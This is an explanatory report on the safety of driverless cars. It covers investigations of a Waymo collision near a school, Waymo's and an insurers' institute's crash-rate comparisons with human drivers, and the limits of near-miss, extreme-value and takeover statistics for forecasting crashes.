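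A human driver who slowed to a crawl beside the queue might have avoided the girl, while one driving at the speed limit would have hit her much harder than the Waymo car did. Whether the car performed better than a careful human therefore depends on how fast a careful human drives past a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from a model of reaction times alone.

NHTSA is investigating the broader question of whether the car showed appropriate caution given the school, the time of day and the children nearby, including whether it kept to posted speed limits. Of the five stages, this question concerns the decision stage.

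NHTSA is also examining what the car did after the impact. It stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Unlike the Cruise car, it did not move off while the injured person's position was uncertain.

NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the collision and the Austin school-bus incident as ongoing cases, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause for either. In November 2026, The Straits Times still listed both agencies' Santa Monica investigations without a result.

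## Fleet records: crash rates and whether near misses predict crashes

Recalls and investigations describe failures but seldom give the number of miles between them. Researchers compare driverless fleets with human drivers by calculating crashes per mile. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers do, according to both the company's own figures and a study by an insurers' institute. Forecasting crashes from near misses is much harder than measuring past crash rates.

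### Waymo's figures

Waymo publishes the largest comparison. The latest release, from September 2026, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

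| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The crash counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation on those counts. They account only for random variation in Waymo's crashes, not for errors in the figures for human drivers.

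Waymo (2026) reports a larger reduction in serious crashes with each release, from 92 per cent at 170 million miles to 94 per cent at 220 million. The percentages from all three releases are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, with none added in the last 100 million miles. But Waymo classes a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, so recent cases may still be missing.

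Waymo's staff produce these figures, but the company publishes its mileage and the report number of each crash, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo says its peer-reviewed 2025 study, which covered 56.7 million miles, found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian injury crashes. The newer figures use the same method, but journal reviewers haven't checked them.

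Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say the average human-driven fleet includes old cars, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Insurance claims provide partial evidence against this. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86 and 90 per cent fewer than the latest generation of those cars.

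### An insurers' institute counts again

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, paid for a separate study. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Waymo still supplied its own mileage figures, because federal rules don't require companies to report them.

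Driverless fleets had to report almost any contact, while people often don't tell the police about a scrape. Teoh and colleagues therefore read 736 crash reports from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 per cent of them.

On that basis, Waymo had 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68 per cent (95 per cent interval: 60 to 75). Crashes with a known injury were 81 per cent less frequent, although Waymo had only 14 of them. The reduction ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher, but that result is based on two crashes.

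The team read crash reports to judge which crashes were reportable. This method is subjective, but its results agree with other evidence. Police were involved in 68 per cent of the crashes the team considered reportable and 16 per cent of the rest. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

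In both analyses, the improvement is smallest where another driver runs into the back of the Waymo car. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40 per cent less often, a difference that could be due to chance. In Waymo's own figures, its cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, and 15 crashes at intersections where human drivers would have had 404.

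### How the human benchmark changes the result

Waymo's human benchmark is much higher than the rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. The table shows injury crashes per million miles, with Waymo's latest rates compared against both:

| City | Waymo cars | Humans, Waymo's benchmark | Humans, Teoh and colleagues | Reduction against each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.36 | 71% / 59% |
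| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.28 | 90% / 48% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.75 | 65% / 51% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.44 | 84% / 64% |

Under-reporting explains part of the gap. Waymo assumes that human drivers leave 32 per cent of injury crashes unreported, so it counts 100 reported crashes as 147. Without this correction, its overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 74 per cent. The 32 per cent figure is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true share may differ between cities.

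The rest of the gap comes mostly from geography. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas, which for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding places. Weighting makes sense because dense districts have more crashes. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo cite a study of an automated fleet in San Francisco, which found that after the fleet's commercial launch, human drivers on its mix of streets would have crashed over 30 per cent more often than the county average. Even so, the size of the San Francisco reduction depends heavily on the benchmark.

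The lower benchmark is unfair to Waymo because it leaves out unreported human crashes, while Waymo's count includes every alleged injury. The Waymo and human data also cover different years. Waymo's rate is still about half the human rate or less in all four cities, so its cars appear safer with either benchmark, though the size of the gap depends on which one is used.

### Roads, weather and empty seats

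Both comparisons exclude freeways from the human figures, so the entries into closed freeway lanes that led to two recalls in 2026 do not affect the results.

None of the cities gets much snow, so the figures can't be applied to driving in it. Waymo also suspends service in some storms, while the human benchmark includes crashes during those storms. This difference probably has little effect on the total, because only 5 per cent of the human crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data happened on wet roads. Even without any of those crashes, the reduction would still be about 67 per cent if the human mileage stayed the same.

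Street type may matter more, since crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, though the limit was unknown for another 24 per cent.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a preprint covering every company that reports driverless crashes, Jang (2026) reported that someone was hurt in 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes and 66 per cent of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44 per cent and narrowed the gap by about 42 per cent.

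Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in Waymo's own figures, because airbags deploy whether or not a passenger is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82 per cent as well.

### What 271 million miles say about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. For a rough comparison, Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers include 4,895 vehicles involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

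Three Waymo crashes are classed as causing serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, unless police reports are still outstanding. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes over this distance about 15 per cent of the time. It would have none about 0.25 per cent of the time, so if none of the three was fatal, that would be strong evidence of a lower death rate.

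The answer also depends on what the rate counts. Scanlon and colleagues give the American death rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's distance. That rate counts people killed on all roads, while the figure of 2.2 counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes on roads other than freeways. A two-car collision that kills one person adds one to the first count and two to the second. The second rate is the better match for a driverless fleet, because the fleet's record includes every crash that involves one of its cars.

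Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This supports the expectation of fewer deaths, but the simulations covered only crashes that people caused, so they leave out deaths that only an automated system would cause.

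### Dawn, dusk and turning

An overall crash rate can hide conditions in which a fleet does badly. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) looked for such conditions in earlier Californian data in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (*Nature Communications*). They matched each of 548 crashes involving automated cars with five crashes involving human drivers that happened at the same or a similar place and at a similar time and day of the week.

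The odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated cars as for human drivers (95 per cent interval 2.55 to 10.79). The odds that the vehicle had been turning were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78), and the odds that it had been raining were about a third as high. The researchers suggest that changing light interferes with the sensors and that turning requires a car to process more information about its surroundings.

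The study compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven, so these ratios don't mean that automated cars crash five times as often at dusk. Suppose human drivers have 1,000 crashes over some distance, 50 of them at dusk, and automated cars have 200 over the same distance, 43 of them at dusk. The odds that a crash happened at dusk are 50 to 950 for human drivers and 43 to 157 for automated cars, a ratio of about 5.2, even though the automated cars had fewer crashes at dusk.

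The dusk result also looks fragile. In the full data, which include driver-assistance systems, dawn and dusk account for 3.5 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes and 4.9 per cent of human ones, so the unmatched comparison gives the opposite result. Among crashes matched by time of day, whether it was dusk depends mainly on the season, and few matched groups may contain both dusk and non-dusk crashes.

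Later evidence on turning is more favourable to driverless cars, though it measures something different. Jang examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in which one vehicle turned across another's path. Their share of driverless crashes was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share of human-driver crashes. Jang warns that the two studies are not directly comparable, because Abdel-Aty and Ding's data combine all kinds of turning movements and are not limited to driverless operation.

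Jang's result depends on a language model that sorted the crash reports into types, and the reports' fixed fields aren't enough to check how well it recognised turns across another vehicle's path. When Jang used only the recorded movements and counted every left turn or U-turn as this type, the driverless share stayed below the human share in most tests. The driverless share was higher when Jang reweighted the human crashes to resemble driverless conditions.

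### Near misses as a substitute for crashes

Crash rates describe past driving, and a company that has just changed its software can't wait for its cars to drive 100 million miles to find out whether the change was dangerous. Engineers therefore look for events, called surrogate safety measures, that are more common than crashes and might predict them.

The best-known measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, 18 metres behind a cyclist riding at 18 kilometres an hour, closes the gap at 8.9 metres a second, so the time to collision is about two seconds. The calculation is a crude motion forecast, since it assumes that both keep their speed and direction. While the cyclist is still to one side of the car's path, time to collision has no value, even if the cyclist is about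 to swerve into that path.

Hard braking is easier to record because detecting it requires no information about other road users. But a car may brake hard for a plastic bag as well as for a child, and the records miss cases where a car should have braked but didn't. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (He, Xia and Dai, 2025) examines emergency braking by driverless taxis in China and crash reports from California. Because the two datasets come from different countries, they can't establish whether cars that brake hard more often later crash more often.

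### Extrapolating with extreme value theory

Extreme value theory estimates how often something worse than anything on record will happen. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of measurements. Traffic researchers use it by treating a crash as a near miss in which the time to collision reached zero.

An engineer might first collect every encounter in which the time to collision fell below one second. For each, the excess y is how far below one second it fell, so a near miss at 0.8 seconds has an excess of 0.2 and a crash has an excess of 1. Under fairly general conditions, the share of near misses with an excess greater than y is approximately

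(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the typical size of the excess, and ξ sets how quickly large ones die out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose σ is 0.1 seconds:

| ξ | Near misses for each crash |
|---|---|
| −0.05 | About 1,050,000 |
| 0 | About 22,000 |
| 0.05 | About 3,300 |

With 1,000 recorded near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.03, so all three values could fit the same data, even though their forecasts differ by a factor of more than 300. Recording 100,000 near misses would reduce the standard error to about 0.003 and narrow the range of forecasts considerably.

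However, the method works only if crashes are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces near misses. If that assumption is wrong, more data won't help. A driver who brakes late fits the assumption, because he may stop half a metre short nine times and hit something the tenth. But a driver who has fallen asleep doesn't brake, and goes from normal driving to a crash with few near misses in between.

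### Checking a forecast against real crashes

A validation study compares the forecast with crashes that later occur, which takes years at a single junction. Even if a forecast of two crashes a year is correct, there is a 14 per cent chance of a year with none and a 5 per cent chance of a year with five or more. Researchers therefore have to combine data from many junctions or many millions of miles, and they should finalise the forecast before they see the crash data.

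Waymo's data can also be used to test whether milder crashes predict severe ones. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo would have had about ten serious crashes for its 183 injury crashes, but it had three. If the average were ten, three or fewer would occur only about 1 per cent of the time.

The human ratio probably fails because Waymo has a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of its injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark, and far fewer are intersection crashes. The error favours Waymo here, but another fleet, or a new software version, could have few minor crashes and an unusually high share of deadly ones. The human ratio would then underestimate the number of deadly crashes. A conversion from near misses to crashes may likewise not hold for a different kind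 of driver.

Simulation can estimate a crash rate without using near misses. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes. It estimated one crash every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate. The software received perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate excludes crashes caused by sensing or recognition failures. The team considers the result a validation of its method, but only a comparison with Autoware's crashes on real roads could validate it.

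### Why takeover counts mislead

Another common statistic is the number of miles test cars travel between takeovers by their safety drivers. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, examined early test data that included 12 crashes. The automated car was at fault in only one, when it wrongly expected another vehicle to give way. Monthly crashes rose with monthly miles (correlation 0.73), which supports measuring crashes per mile but doesn't show that takeovers predict crashes.

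A takeover count combines different kinds of events. In Abdel-Aty and Ding's summary of the same study, system failures accounted for 56 per cent of takeovers, and drivers initiated 27 per cent. The share initiated by drivers depends on how cautious they are.

Suppose that in 10,000 miles, company A's safety drivers take control 50 times, once to prevent a crash, and company B's take control five times, three of them to prevent a crash. Without safety drivers, B's cars would have crashed three times as often as A's, even though B had a tenth as many takeovers. A company can also lower its count by testing on easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. And drivers don't always take over in time when the system fails dangerously, as Uber's crash in Tempe showed.

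A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so the closest equivalent to a takeover is a request for remote help. A low number of requests is no better a sign than a low number of takeovers, because the car may be handling situations well or failing to detect when it needs help.

### Hazards that give no near miss

The failures behind the 2026 recalls would hardly appear in any of these measures. The car in San Antonio slowed down before it entered the floodwater, so it may not have braked hard, and a time to collision requires an object to collide with. A car that drives between cones into an empty closed lane also does not come close to hitting anything until it reaches a worker or a parked lorry, so cars could enter closed lanes repeatedly without a near miss before one killed someone.

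The car's own records leave out other near misses because of recognition errors. If the software has no track for a cyclist, it can't calculate a time to collision, even if the cyclist passes within centimetres. Uber's software kept restarting Elaine Herzberg's track, so for most of the 5.6 seconds before the impact it would have recorded no conflict with a pedestrian. An engineer would have to recalculate the time to collision from the raw sensor data with better software, or from a separate camera.

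If all of a fleet's recorded near misses involve other vehicles, a curve fitted to them using extreme value theory describes only crashes with other vehicles and gives no information about floods. For floods, as for closed lanes, engineers need a failure rate per encounter.

### A safer fleet that keeps failing

Suppose a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles, about the distance Waymo's cars drove in the first half of 2026. In ordinary traffic it has injury crashes at Waymo's current rate of 0.67 per million miles. That makes 67 crashes, compared with 377 for human drivers by Waymo's benchmark. Suppose the fleet also comes to 1,000 flooded streets and closed lanes and drives into 200 of them, while human drivers would drive into ten. If one in 20 of these failures injures somebody, the fleet has ten more injury crashes, for a total of 77.

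The fleet's total is then 77, which is still 80 per cent below the human figure, compared with 82 per cent without the floods and closed lanes. Yet the fleet has failed more than once a day, 20 times as often as people would in the same places. The fleet would have to fail in this way about 6,200 times in the same distance before its overall injury rate reached that of human drivers.
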